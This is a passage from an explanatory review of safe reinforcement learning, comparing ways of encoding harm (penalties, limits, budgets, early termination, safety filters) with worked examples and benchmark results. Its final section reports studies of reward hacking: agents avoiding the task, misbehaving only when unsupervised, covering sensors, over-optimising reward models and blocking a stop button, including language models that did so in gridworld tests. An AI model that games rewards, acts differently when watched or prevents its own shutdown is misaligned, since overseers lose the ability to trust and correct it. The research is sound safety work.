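### Did the agent stall on purpose?

The step cost may explain the observing agent's failure. An agent that loses reward every turn can stop the losses by stalling, as in the earlier examples where ending the episode improves the score. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 per turn. An interview that runs for 25 turns without resolving everything scores −2.5, and one that ends by stalling on the third turn scores −0.3. Resolving every topic in 20 turns scores 8, so the best policy is still to finish the job. But with 20 turns of work left, continuing is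 worthwhile only if the estimated chance of earning the bonus is at least 20%, and an untrained agent has no basis for an estimate that high.

The penalty would remove this incentive. The interview ends as soon as the index reaches 0.10, so the agent receives its largest penalty on the final turn. This is in effect a terminal penalty, which also corrected the delivery robot's behaviour on its last trips.

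Under the stall rule, the observing agent resolved fewer topics than the baseline and had a slightly higher stalling index, which fits the explanation that it used the index to end episodes. But the difference in the index is small relative to the variation between runs, and the paper doesn't test the explanation. Panagopoulos and colleagues used the same step cost throughout and conclude only that agents need an explicit penalty to learn to avoid the stall.

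Alternatively, interviews may have ended too early for the agent to discover the bonus. Training with a step cost of zero would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the reason to stop early while leaving the bonus just as hard to find.

From these results, Panagopoulos and colleagues recommend using the index only as an observation when repetition merely wastes time, and adding a penalty when repetition can end the task. Their evidence comes from one simulated interview with prewritten answers, and the main comparison is between one penalty setting and no penalty. A real witness might tolerate or need some repetition.

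### A running total, with and without a penalty

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* tests whether an agent that observes its total harm also needs a penalty for exceeding the limit. One task is an 8-by-8 grid with 18 pits. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. Each pit adds between 1 and 1.5 units of harm, and the limit is an average of 2. A short path leads through the pits, but the safe path is much longer, so the agent has to explore a lot to find it.

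The comparison covers five runs each of three versions of soft actor-critic: the plain algorithm, one that observes the running total of harm, and one that observes the total and also incurs the penalty. In the grid world, only the version with the penalty earned a high reward while meeting the limit. The other task was driving on a simulated four-lane highway, where harm was the time the car spent above a set speed in the rightmost lane. There, the version that only observed the total was safe but too conservative, and adding the penalty corrected this.

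It is odd that a penalty would make an agent bolder. The paper attributes this to the adaptive penalty weight, which falls by 5% whenever all the episodes in a group stay below the limit. That explanation seems incomplete, because even a shrinking penalty is harsher than no penalty.

The version with "only state augmentation" also filters its actions, which may explain why it learned caution on the highway when observation alone had no such effect in the tests by Sootla and colleagues and by Quint and colleagues. The filter estimates the future harm of each action, rules out those that would take the total past the limit, and picks the least harmful action if none is acceptable. This agent therefore had a constraint on every step as well as an observation. A penalty might then help by keeping the agent out of situations where the filter overrides its choice, though the paper doesn't test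 this. As in the interviews, no version had the penalty alone.

The right penalty weight also depended on the task. In the grid world, the agent did well with each of the fixed weights tested, 1, 5 and 10. On the highway, only a weight of 1 worked well, and larger weights made the agent behave much as it would under a ban on any violation.

*Safety Modulation* (2025) argues that penalties based only on the harm so far underestimate imminent violations, so agents often overshoot the limit. This objection is weaker for an agent that observes its running total of harm, because it can learn value estimates that include a penalty a few steps ahead.

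### A small example with three encodings

A later version of the work, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), adds an example small enough to check by hand. An agent chooses among three paths, and average harm must not exceed 4. Two paths are risky, and each gives a reward of 8 and causes 5 units of harm. The third is safe, and it gives a reward of 3 and causes 3 units of harm.

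Jiang and colleagues compare three ways of encoding the limit:

- With a Lagrange multiplier λ, every path loses λ times its harm. The safe path scores highest when 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5.
- With their own penalty, only paths that exceed the limit lose anything. The safe path scores highest when 3 exceeds 8 − 5w, so any weight w above 1 is enough.
- With a hard budget, as in Sauté RL, a path over the limit scores minus infinity, so the agent always takes the safe path and earns 3.

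For the multiplier and the penalty, Jiang and colleagues also require the agent to take each path at least 10% of the time. With either method, the agent then takes the safe path 80% of the time and earns 4 on average. The paper gives the average harm as 3.8, but its own numbers give 3.4. They conclude that the hard budget is too conservative and that their penalty needs a much lower weight than the multiplier does.

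The claim about the weight is correct. The claim about the hard budget depends on the 10% rule, which the researchers had to drop for that method because any use of a risky path would score minus infinity. Without the rule, all three methods always choose the safe path and earn 3. The best policy under an average limit takes a risky path half the time and earns 5.5, but none of the methods finds it. The comparison therefore changed both the encoding and the set of permitted policies, and the change in permitted policies accounts for the whole difference in reward.

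### Six methods on the same tasks

Another weakness of comparisons between published methods is that each team writes its own code and tends to tune its own method most carefully. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library that puts many methods into one framework. The library's documentation, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives results on 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks after 10 million training steps, with a harm limit of 25 per episode.

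All the agents in the table below are built on TRPO except CPO, which uses a closely related update. Simmer, from *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, works like Sauté RL, but a controller adjusts the budget during training. Each cell shows average reward, then average harm. The last column shows the number of tasks on which average harm was 25 or less.

| Method | How harm enters training | Four-legged "ant" with a speed limit | Car drives to goals | Car drives to goals, more hazards | Simple robot presses buttons | Tasks within the limit |
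|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | not at all | 6,030 / 933 | 36.6 / 56 | 32.2 / 191 | 30.6 / 134 | 0 of 14 |
| CPO | limit on each update | 3,100 / 14 | 25.5 / 43 | 3.6 / 33 | 4.0 / 40 | 6 of 14 |
| Lagrangian | limit, adjustable penalty | 3,040 / 20 | 27.0 / 27 | 3.7 / 40 | 6.9 / 31 | 7 of 14 |
| PID Lagrangian | limit, adjustable penalty | 3,050 / 15 | 25.5 / 29 | 1.8 / 17 | 6.4 / 28 | 10 of 14 |
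| Sauté | observed budget, changed reward | 2,510 / 8 | 16.7 / 24 | 1.8 / 32 | −3.1 / 9 | 11 of 14 |
| Simmer | observed budget, changed reward | 3,020 / 17 | 15.1 / 23 | 0.9 / 27 | −1.4 / 2 | 12 of 14 |
| Early termination | episode ends | 3,050 / 0.4 | 22.1 / 18 | 7.1 / 23 | 9.5 / 25 | 14 of 14 |

The six tasks with speed limits show little difference between the methods. Every method kept average harm within the limit on every task, except the Lagrangian agent on the humanoid. Its average of 60 had a standard deviation of 117, so it probably reflects a few very bad results. The eight navigation tasks are much harder, and CPO exceeded the limit on all of them. But CPO was the safest method on the driving task in Wagner and colleagues' tests with a limit of zero, so a method's ranking may also depend on the limit.

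Sauté and Simmer kept harm low on most tasks, but their reward was negative on all four button-pressing tasks. An agent that stood still would have done about as well at these tasks, and more safely. On one of them, the Sauté agent caused 75 units of harm.

The encoding may not be the only cause. According to OmniSafe's documentation, the library by default rescales rewards and harm signals to a standard range before the agent learns from them, but its Sauté agents don't support this. Sauté and Simmer also change both the observation and the reward, so the benchmark can't show how much each change contributed.

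### What an average harm of exactly 25 means

Early termination met the harm limit on every task and earned the highest reward of the six methods on six of the eight navigation tasks, but the termination rule most likely still applied during testing. On five of those eight tasks, its average harm was 25.00 with a spread of 0.00, which means that practically every test episode reached the limit of 25 units and went no further.

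If so, these agents used up the whole allowance and then the episode stopped; they had not learned to stay within the limit. An agent that reaches 25 units after 250 steps does harm four times as fast as one that spreads the same amount over a full 1,000-step episode, yet both have the same average harm per episode. Ray and colleagues' harm rate, which divides harm by the number of steps, would differ between the two.

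The measurement is fair if someone will switch the robot off at 25 units, but it is of little use for judging a robot that will keep running. The same problem puts an agent whose episodes end early at a disadvantage in the reward figures, because it has less time to collect reward.

The speed-limit tasks give better evidence for early termination. On four of the six, including the ant task, average harm was below 1, so the stopping rule can't explain the low harm. Reward was close to that of the other methods on most of these tasks. The ant earns about 3 points per step, so it loses a lot if its episode ends early, whereas the button-pressing robot earns less than 10 points in a whole episode. This difference fits the earlier calculation for the delivery robot, which took care only while it had enough future reward to lose. But slowing down is also an easier way to avoid harm than steering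 through clutter, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two explanations.

### When the learner matters more than the encoding

OmniSafe also ran five of the methods with PPO in place of TRPO. Rewards on the easier driving task changed as follows:

| Method | Reward with PPO | Reward with TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 13.3 | 27.0 |
| PID Lagrangian | 10.6 | 25.5 |
| Sauté | 7.1 | 16.7 |
| Simmer | 8.5 | 15.1 |
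| Early termination | 17.9 | 22.1 |

Changing the learner doubled or nearly doubled the reward for the first four methods, and it also changed the ranking. Early termination earned the most with PPO but less than both Lagrangian methods with TRPO. A researcher who tested with only one learner could therefore have ranked either encoding higher on this task, depending on the learner.

The same problem affects comparisons in which the learner changes along with the encoding, such as Sun and colleagues' maze tests. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares two learners with nearly the same encoding. Both agents cross a square with a puddle in the middle, observe their total harm and incur a penalty for exceeding the limit. The agent based on a deep Q-network stayed within the limit but never reached the goal. The one based on soft actor-critic, which also had the action filter,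 earned more reward and did less harm.

### Harm over the whole of training

OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the harm in episodes from throughout training, for several PPO agents on four tasks with five random seeds. The plain Lagrangian agent consistently sought high reward and had the largest swings in harm. PID control markedly reduced the worst violations, and the Sauté agent also had smaller extremes and more episodes within the limit. PID's advantage is clearer here than in Spoor and colleagues' study, which found no consistent improvement.

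However, OmniSafe left out data points more than three standard deviations from the average before drawing these plots. That makes the curves easier to read, but it can remove the episodes that matter most in a comparison of worst violations.

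## Does learning about harm early make an agent stop exploring?

Suppose the delivery robot trains with a penalty weight of 5. The short route scores 9 on average and the long route 6, so the short route is better. The robot tries each route once, then always takes the one with the higher average score. If its first trip on the short route ends in a bump, that trip scores 5, and the robot never tries the short route again. This happens in about one training run in five.

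A robot that underrates the short route stops taking it, so it never makes the trips that would raise its estimate. If it overrates the route, it keeps using it, and the bumps that follow bring the estimate down.

Many learning algorithms make the agent occasionally try other actions at random, so it can return to an action it had abandoned. At a weight of 5, one short trip without a bump raises the route's average to 7.5, and the robot returns to that route. At a weight of 19, the short route is still slightly better (6.2 against 6), but the first trip with a bump scores −9, and the robot then needs four trips without one to raise the average above 6. A neural network tends to give similar values to places that look alike, so one collision in a corridor may lower the estimated value of every corridor in the building.

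### Primacy bias

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* attributes this early over-caution to *primacy bias*. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Its tests involved no harm signal. In one, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and the algorithm updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps before normal training resumed. The robot still had not recovered almost a million steps later.

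In another test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a fresh agent, which learned quickly. The data had been good enough, but the first agent's networks could no longer learn from them. The researchers addressed this by periodically resetting some or all of the network layers while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, the resets raised soft actor-critic's average score from 501 to 656, excluding the best and worst quarters of runs.

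The delivery robot has a different problem. Its estimate fits its data, but it hasn't made the trips that would correct the estimate. A fresh network trained on the same data would also prefer the long route. A reset can help such an agent only by making it try things again, including harmful things. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* reports that resetting a deep Q-network that had become too cautious led to significantly more accidents and did not improve its performance much.

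### An agent that paces near its starting point

In one experiment, that kind of agent trained on a small grid island. It earned a reward only at the goal, and stepping into the water ended the episode with a penalty. Each episode used one of four maps, so the agent couldn't just memorise a route. Its value estimates became low everywhere, inland as well as on the shore. It soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps.

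The researchers then let the agent observe each square's distance from the nearest water, and kept the penalty and the termination rule. The network could now lower its estimates near the water without lowering them everywhere else. The agent explored more of the island and learned the best policy.

In larger tasks nobody can supply that distance, so the full method learns a forecast to replace it. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps left before harm occurred. States from a harmless episode get the maximum label, 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. A second network learns to predict these labels and outputs a probability for each range of steps, which the agent observes.

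The table shows the results of adding the forecast to three methods that already have a harm limit or budget, with five runs each. CRPO alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that reduce harm. The tasks are turning a pen in a robot hand, driving in traffic, and steering a simple robot to goals. Accidents and harm are counted over all of training.

| Method | Pen: reward | Pen: times dropped | Driving: success | Driving: total harm | Goals: reward | Goals: harm per 100 steps |
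|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 6,667 | 9% | 2,715 | 6.3 | 1.61 |
| CPO with forecast | 7,176 | 4,797 | 47% | 1,997 | 11.6 | 1.49 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 5,752 | 22% | 2,966 | 7.5 | 1.58 |
| CRPO with forecast | 8,800 | 4,626 | 53% | 2,889 | 10.5 | 1.51 |
| Sauté | 3,831 | 9,100 | 8% | 10,170 | 3.6 | 1.08 |
| Sauté with forecast | 4,094 | 6,316 | 15% | 8,682 | 4.5 | 1.05 |

The forecast increased reward and reduced harm in every pair, though the driving results varied widely between runs. On the goal task, the limit of 10 units per episode corresponds to 1 unit per 100 steps. The forecast removed only about a fifth of CPO's harm above that limit, but it nearly doubled the reward.

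A forecast that used only the current policy's episodes helped less. This fits the explanation of over-caution, because once an agent stops visiting a region, only its older episodes contain information about it.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* also reports training CPO on the pen task in separate runs with progressively lower harm limits. As the limit fell, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at turning it. At a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, the hand did not move. The paper attributes this to bad early experience, but CPO may instead have been stuck taking recovery steps, as in Wagner and colleagues' example with a limit of zero. Each limit stayed fixed for the whole run, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a designer tightens the limit partway through.

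### When less exploration protects someone

If the delivery robot takes the short route 1,000 times on a real pavement, it bumps into about 200 people. Avoiding the route early spares most of them. If the robot also avoids an empty side street because it resembles the passage, it protects nobody and loses a useful route. In a simulator, avoiding either route protects nobody.

One way to tell the two kinds apart is to look for a method that explores more without doing more harm in training. If one exists, avoiding the extra exploration wasn't preventing harm. By this test, at least some of plain CPO's caution in the table was unnecessary, since the agents with the forecast earned more and did less harm.

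Total harm is not always the right measure for this test. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two episodes with similar totals. In one, the agent spends eight consecutive steps inside a forbidden area. In the other, it repeatedly touches the edge for at most three steps at a time, and so learns more about where the boundary lies. The paper proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of harmful steps as a share of the episode. This measure suits harm that builds up with time, but it is useless if a single contact is catastrophic.

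Their test task shows the second kind of loss. The agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a forbidden circle, which has permitted corridors cut into it. On the two hardest versions, none of five constrained algorithms settled in the best corridor while respecting the limit. An agent that settles in a shallower corridor does no harm, but its policy is worse than it could have been.

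Constrained agents can also take too much risk. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that CPO and PID Lagrangian agents consistently predicted less future harm than the average measured over 1,000 episodes. An agent that is over its harm limit favours the actions with the lowest predicted harm, and when predictions are noisy, the lowest ones are usually underestimates. Gao and colleagues correct this by assigning extra harm to states that resemble earlier accidents, and they reduce the extra amount when the predictions become too high. The same agent may underestimate harm in the places it visits and overestimate it in the places it has abandoned.

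### Starting with a small budget

Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, starts with a small harm budget and gradually raises it, although the motionless hand might suggest starting with a loose limit. It starts small because smaller budgets had led to smaller bursts of harm. The agent observes how much of the budget remains, as in Sauté RL.

Simmer has two ways of adjusting the budget during training. The first is a PI controller, which is PID control without the derivative term. The designer writes a schedule of reference budgets, and after each round of training the controller changes the actual budget by

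K_P e + K_I × (running total of e), where e = reference budget − measured harm

With the paper's pendulum settings, K_P = 0.01 and K_I = 0.005, the budget falls by 0.15 in the first round if the reference is 20 and measured harm is 30. If the excess persists, the running total makes each further cut larger. The full version also smooths the error and caps the change.

The second way is Q-learning, in which a small separate learner chooses whether to lower, keep or raise the budget by one level. It earns 2 points for lowering the budget when harm is well above it or raising the budget when harm is well below it, and loses 1 point for moving the wrong way. The designer has to list the budgets but doesn't have to decide when to switch between them.

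On the pendulum task, where agents also had Sauté's changed reward, both versions reduced the number of training episodes that went over budget. The PI controller did better, helped by its schedule. Neither version prevented an initial burst of violations, which the paper considers unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

The Safety Gym tests used neither controller and instead raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The agents observed the budget and had a PID-controlled multiplier. Over the whole of training, they caused 22% to 30% less harm on six tasks than ordinary PID Lagrangian agents, which had a budget of 25 throughout. Final reward was similar on most of the tasks. The largest loss was on a driving task, where final reward was 24.0 instead of 27.5.

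The schedule alone can account for nearly all of the reduction in harm. An agent that uses a budget of 25 in full does 2.5 units of harm per 100 steps, and on four of the six tasks the ordinary agents averaged between 2.51 and 2.56. Equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 would give 1.75, and the Simmer agents averaged between 1.77 and 1.83 on the same tasks. The strict start did little lasting damage to reward, which is the more useful finding. Simmer assumes that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the schedule. That was probably true at 10 units here, but CPO could not solve the pen task with a limit of 0.01.

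Starting with a strict budget also takes time, because the agent in effect learns a series of policies. Each budget lasted 200 rounds of 53,248 steps, so the agents reached the final budget only after about 32 million steps.

### Exploring behind a filter

A *safety filter* is a run-time override like the one on the hovering drone. It lets the agent try anything without having an accident that would lower its estimates.

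*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce final performance. Its ideal filter changes an action only if the action could take the system out of its viability kernel, the states from which it can still avoid harm. When the agent chooses action a in state s, the filter carries out φ(s, a), and the agent learns from the reward r(s, φ(s, a)). The filter leaves any policy that never does harm unchanged, so the agent can still find the best safe policy. It turns every other policy into a harmless one, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy.

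The proof assumes that training starts from a safe state and that the filter stays on afterwards. It guarantees the eventual result but not the speed of learning. Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks, using soft actor-critic and a filter that simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback policy. The agents caused no violations in five training runs per task, and they earned at least as much reward as CPO and soft actor-critic with early termination. However, the violation count covers only the training of the driving policy, not the earlier training of the fallback policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

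The formula also shows that a filtered agent cannot learn which of two actions is better if the filter replaces both with the same safe one, because both then receive the same reward. Suppose a filter steers the delivery robot around pedestrians without reducing its reward. A policy that drives straight at people then scores as well as one that avoids them, so training favors neither.

To restore that reason, a designer can penalise the agent whenever the filter corrects it. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied this penalty for a simulated drone flying a figure-eight. The path went slightly outside the permitted area, so the drone could not follow it exactly without leaving that area. The penalty was α times the square of each correction. Episodes began only in states from which the filter could keep the drone safe. Other agents trained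 without a filter and lost a fixed amount of reward for each step in violation. All agents used PPO, with five runs per setting. The reward in the table excludes penalties and cannot exceed 250.

| Training | Reward with filter | Reward with filter removed | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% |
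| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199 | 207 | 75% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

With a small correction penalty, the agent relied on the filter and could barely fly without it. At α = 10, it did equally well on average with and without the filter, but its results varied a lot without the filter. A larger penalty reduced reward. Every agent broke the constraints once the filter was removed, so even a heavily penalised agent hadn't fully learned what the filter was preventing. Training with the filter still produced a few violations because the filter treated the constraints as slightly flexible.

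Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real drone with policies trained in a more detailed simulator. With the filter on, the agent trained at α = 1 scored 316 out of 375. An agent trained with no filter and no penalty scored 264, but one trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 312. The filter's main advantage over that penalty therefore came during training, when it reduced the share of steps in violation from 14% to 6%.

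A filter that blocks too many actions can prevent exploration. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested an existing filter in grid worlds with lava. It usually blocked any action whose estimated value was below the average for the available actions. Some action is almost always below average, so the filter interfered even on open floor. The agent stayed near its starting point and earned no reward. When the researchers applied the filter only in states that resembled known dangerous ones, the agent explored the whole grid and reached the goal, but it also stepped into the lava more often.

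### Starting from a cautious policy

A designer without an ideal filter may still have a policy that is safe but slow. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent explores until the harm so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future harm reaches the harm limit, and then the safe policy takes over.

The agent practises in a learned model of the environment, where it can try harmful actions without real damage. A practice episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still have earned. The agent therefore loses much less reward when an episode ends than it would under ordinary early termination. It also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which counters its tendency to abandon a region after a few bad results.

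Wendl and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from those the cautious policy had trained in. The method stayed within the harm limit throughout training on all five, and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also did so. They then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and kept average harm within the limit throughout. The theoretical guarantee covers only average harm and requires a cautious policy that is safe from the start.

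## Which encodings invite reward hacking?

A delivery robot can lose less reward to its harm signal by stopping deliveries, hitting people where it has no sensor, covering the sensor, or keeping anyone from switching it off. Its designer intends none of these, and how much each one reduces the loss depends on how harm enters training.

### Avoiding harm by not doing the task

A harm penalty or limit can make inaction the best policy, because an agent that does nothing does no harm. If the long route also carried a small risk, say 0.01 bumps per trip, the robot's best policy would be to stay at the depot under either a penalty weight above 600 or a harm limit of zero. Early termination alone is less likely to favor inaction, because as long as rewards are never negative, an attempt that ends in a bump scores at least as much as standing still. That changes if the agent loses points each time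 someone stops it, as with the lander that avoided its supervisor's stops by staying away from the ground.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had this problem with both penalties and limits. They trained video-game characters to reach a goal while meeting three requirements. The characters had to look at a marker 90% of the time, and to stay out of lava and keep some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first used penalties, trying seven weights for each requirement. With the marker alone, many weights worked. With the marker and the lava, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. With low weights, the character ignored a requirement, and high weights distracted it from the goal.

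They then replaced the hand-tuned penalties with limits. Each harm signal is 1 when the character does something undesirable and 0 otherwise, so its average is how often that happens, which the designer can limit directly. The Lagrange multipliers and the weight on the task always add up to 1, which keeps any of them from growing without bound. The character could meet each of five limits when trained with that limit alone. When trained with all five at once, it met them but never learned to reach the goal. Early in training, the broken limits took up nearly all the weight, leaving little for the task. Afterwards, almost any move towards the goal would have broken a limit again.

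The remedy was to make success a constraint too, by requiring the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. It then learned to do the task within all five limits, and learned faster when the multiplier for success also set the weight on the ordinary reward for progress. The comparison with penalties is somewhat uneven, because each run in the penalty search trained for 3 million steps and the runs with five limits trained for 10 million.

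An agent can also avoid a task by ending the episode. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on a text version of a small island, where the agent loses a point with each step and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the water. Most of the models learned to head for the water. They seemed to mistake it for the goal, and they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by walking for a long time.

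### Harm that the detector misses

Suppose the delivery robot whose only bump sensor is on its front can also go through the narrow passage sideways. This is slower and clumsier, but the sensor then misses most of the bumps.

| Way of travelling | Reward | Recorded bumps per trip | Actual bumps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, facing forwards | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short route, sideways | 9 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
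| Long route | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With no harm signal in its training, the robot faces forwards and causes 0.2 bumps per trip. With a penalty weight between about 7 and 60, it goes sideways and causes 0.3 bumps per trip. Under a limit of 0.1 recorded bumps per trip, the best policy is to go sideways on two trips out of three, which causes an average of 0.27 bumps per trip. If a recorded bump ends the shift and forfeits that trip's reward, the robot goes sideways whenever its later trips are worth less than 51 points. If the robot observes its total harm, the total it sees includes only a sixth of its sideways bumps.

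All three incentives therefore make the robot more harmful than it was without them. Tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 slightly increases the harm, because the robot then goes sideways every time. A limit of zero works here, but only because the front sensor still detects a few of the sideways bumps. If it detected none, no limit or weight would help.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a similar fault. A cleaning robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It earns reward when a sensor counts fewer dirty cells. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug, and the sensor gives the same reading either way. A deep Q-network trained on this reward laid two rugs and put nothing in the bin.

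Osei describes the remedy as constrained reinforcement learning, but it is a penalty with a fixed weight of 2. The harm signal is 1 for each patch the robot covers, plus 1 if time runs out while it is carrying dirt. Every patch that stops looking dirty is in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot, so

patches that no longer look dirty = patches delivered + total harm signal

The harm signal measures exactly how much the sensor overstates the cleaning. With the penalty, the robot laid no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. It was still carrying a third at the end, which counts as gaming under the paper's definition.

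Besides receiving the penalty, the second robot trained for longer, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The penalty removes the reason to hide dirt, but the robot still has to learn how to clean. Osei also proves that blocking the robot after K units of harm would keep the true amount of cleaning within K patches of the sensor's figure, though the experiments don't test this. A robot that never touches the dirt would also satisfy that guarantee. The guarantee also requires the designer to list every way to fool the sensor, which is possible on a grid with six actions.

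Some detectors work only part of the time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a task in which a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see when it is. In Çağatan and Zhao's text version, a language model with 14 billion parameters reached an average reward of about 40, near the maximum, but only about 25 on a hidden safety score. To earn that much reward, it must have avoided the tile in most supervised episodes, so the lower safety score suggests that it crossed the tile when unsupervised. Untrained models from the same family showed no such gap. The observation makes the hack possible, because an agent that couldn't see the supervisor would have to behave the same way in both cases.

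Penalising detected misbehaviour can therefore teach an agent to avoid detection instead of avoiding the misbehaviour.

### Interfering with the sensor

If the delivery robot could cover a working sensor, it would take the short route on every trip and earn 10. What it gains by doing so depends on what it would have earned otherwise:

| Encoding | Gain per trip from covering the sensor |
|---|---|
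| Penalty weight of 5 | 1 |
| Penalty weight above 20 | 4 |
| Limit of 0.1 bumps per trip | 2 |
| Limit of 0.2 or more | 0 |
| Early termination, ten-trip shift | 3.8 |
| Observation only | 0 |

The more strongly an encoding discourages a robot from taking a harmful shortcut, the more the robot gains by disabling the sensor that detects the harm. If harm is only an observation, it doesn't affect the robot's reward, so the robot has no incentive to tamper with the sensor or to avoid the harm.

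The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes *input tampering*, in which an agent manipulates the inputs to its reward function, from rewriting the code that computes the reward and from influencing the people who give feedback. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe design principles that together remove the incentive to tamper with either the reward function or its inputs.

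Another gridworld tests for input tampering. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Without any training on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the reward it observed and 3.4 on the hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered. Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with the model exploiting the faulty observation. But their prompts didn't state the goal, so this may not have been deliberate cheating. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.0 on both measures.

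### How a limit can reduce the pressure on a faulty signal

The zero for a loose limit in the table reflects a real advantage. When recorded harm is already below the limit, the robot has no reason to lower it further, so it has no reason to tamper with the sensor. The same reasoning applies to a faulty reward, which may be a good guide only up to some level.

Reward hacking occurs in language models trained on human feedback. A *reward model*, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the language model's output. After enough training, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

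In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop training from pushing scores past the point where text quality starts to fall. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One automatic score measured how closely the wording matched a human's reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other measures of text quality in place of human judgement. As training raised either score, this average rose and then fell. The researchers call the turning points *proxy points*. The best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate turning points because the scores are correlated.

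In the two most successful versions, the main objective was to stay close to the original model. One version required each score to reach at least its proxy point, and the other required each score to match it exactly. In the exact version, the multiplier can turn negative, so exceeding the proxy point loses reward. Both versions beat ordinary PPO over five runs, after the same number of preliminary runs for tuning. The exact version also held up better than PPO when training lasted three times as long.

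A third version maximised both scores but capped each at its proxy point. This version is the closest to a harm limit, but it did less well, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The thresholds also had to be accurate, since moving them 10% up or down made the results worse. Finding them requires some access to the true measure of quality, and a designer with plenty of access to it would not need the faulty measure.

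More recent methods mostly limit something other than the score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) constrains the distribution of the model's answers, using the reward model's internal representation of them. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts training updates to directions taken from runs without hacking. In tests on mathematical reasoning, this preserved more of the model's performance and delayed the use of shortcuts, but did not prevent it.

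*IR³* (2026) estimates how much of a model's reward comes from hacking. It can then either subtract a fixed multiple of that amount as a penalty or constrain its average to stay below a cap, using a Lagrange multiplier. Neither method accounts for hacks that the estimate misses.

### Preventing the stop

An agent that loses later reward when a person stops it has an incentive to keep that person away from the stop button, even if it has not learned what the button does. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent may lock a door while exploring and learn that its episodes then last longer and yield more reward.

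Leike and colleagues built a gridworld for this problem too. The agent earns 50 points at the goal and loses 1 per step. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. A longer route passes over a button that disables the freeze. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the route lengths as 8 and 12 steps, so the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29 points and the route over the button earns 38. In Çağatan and Zhao's tests, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did not press the button and got a high safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing tile for an item to collect.

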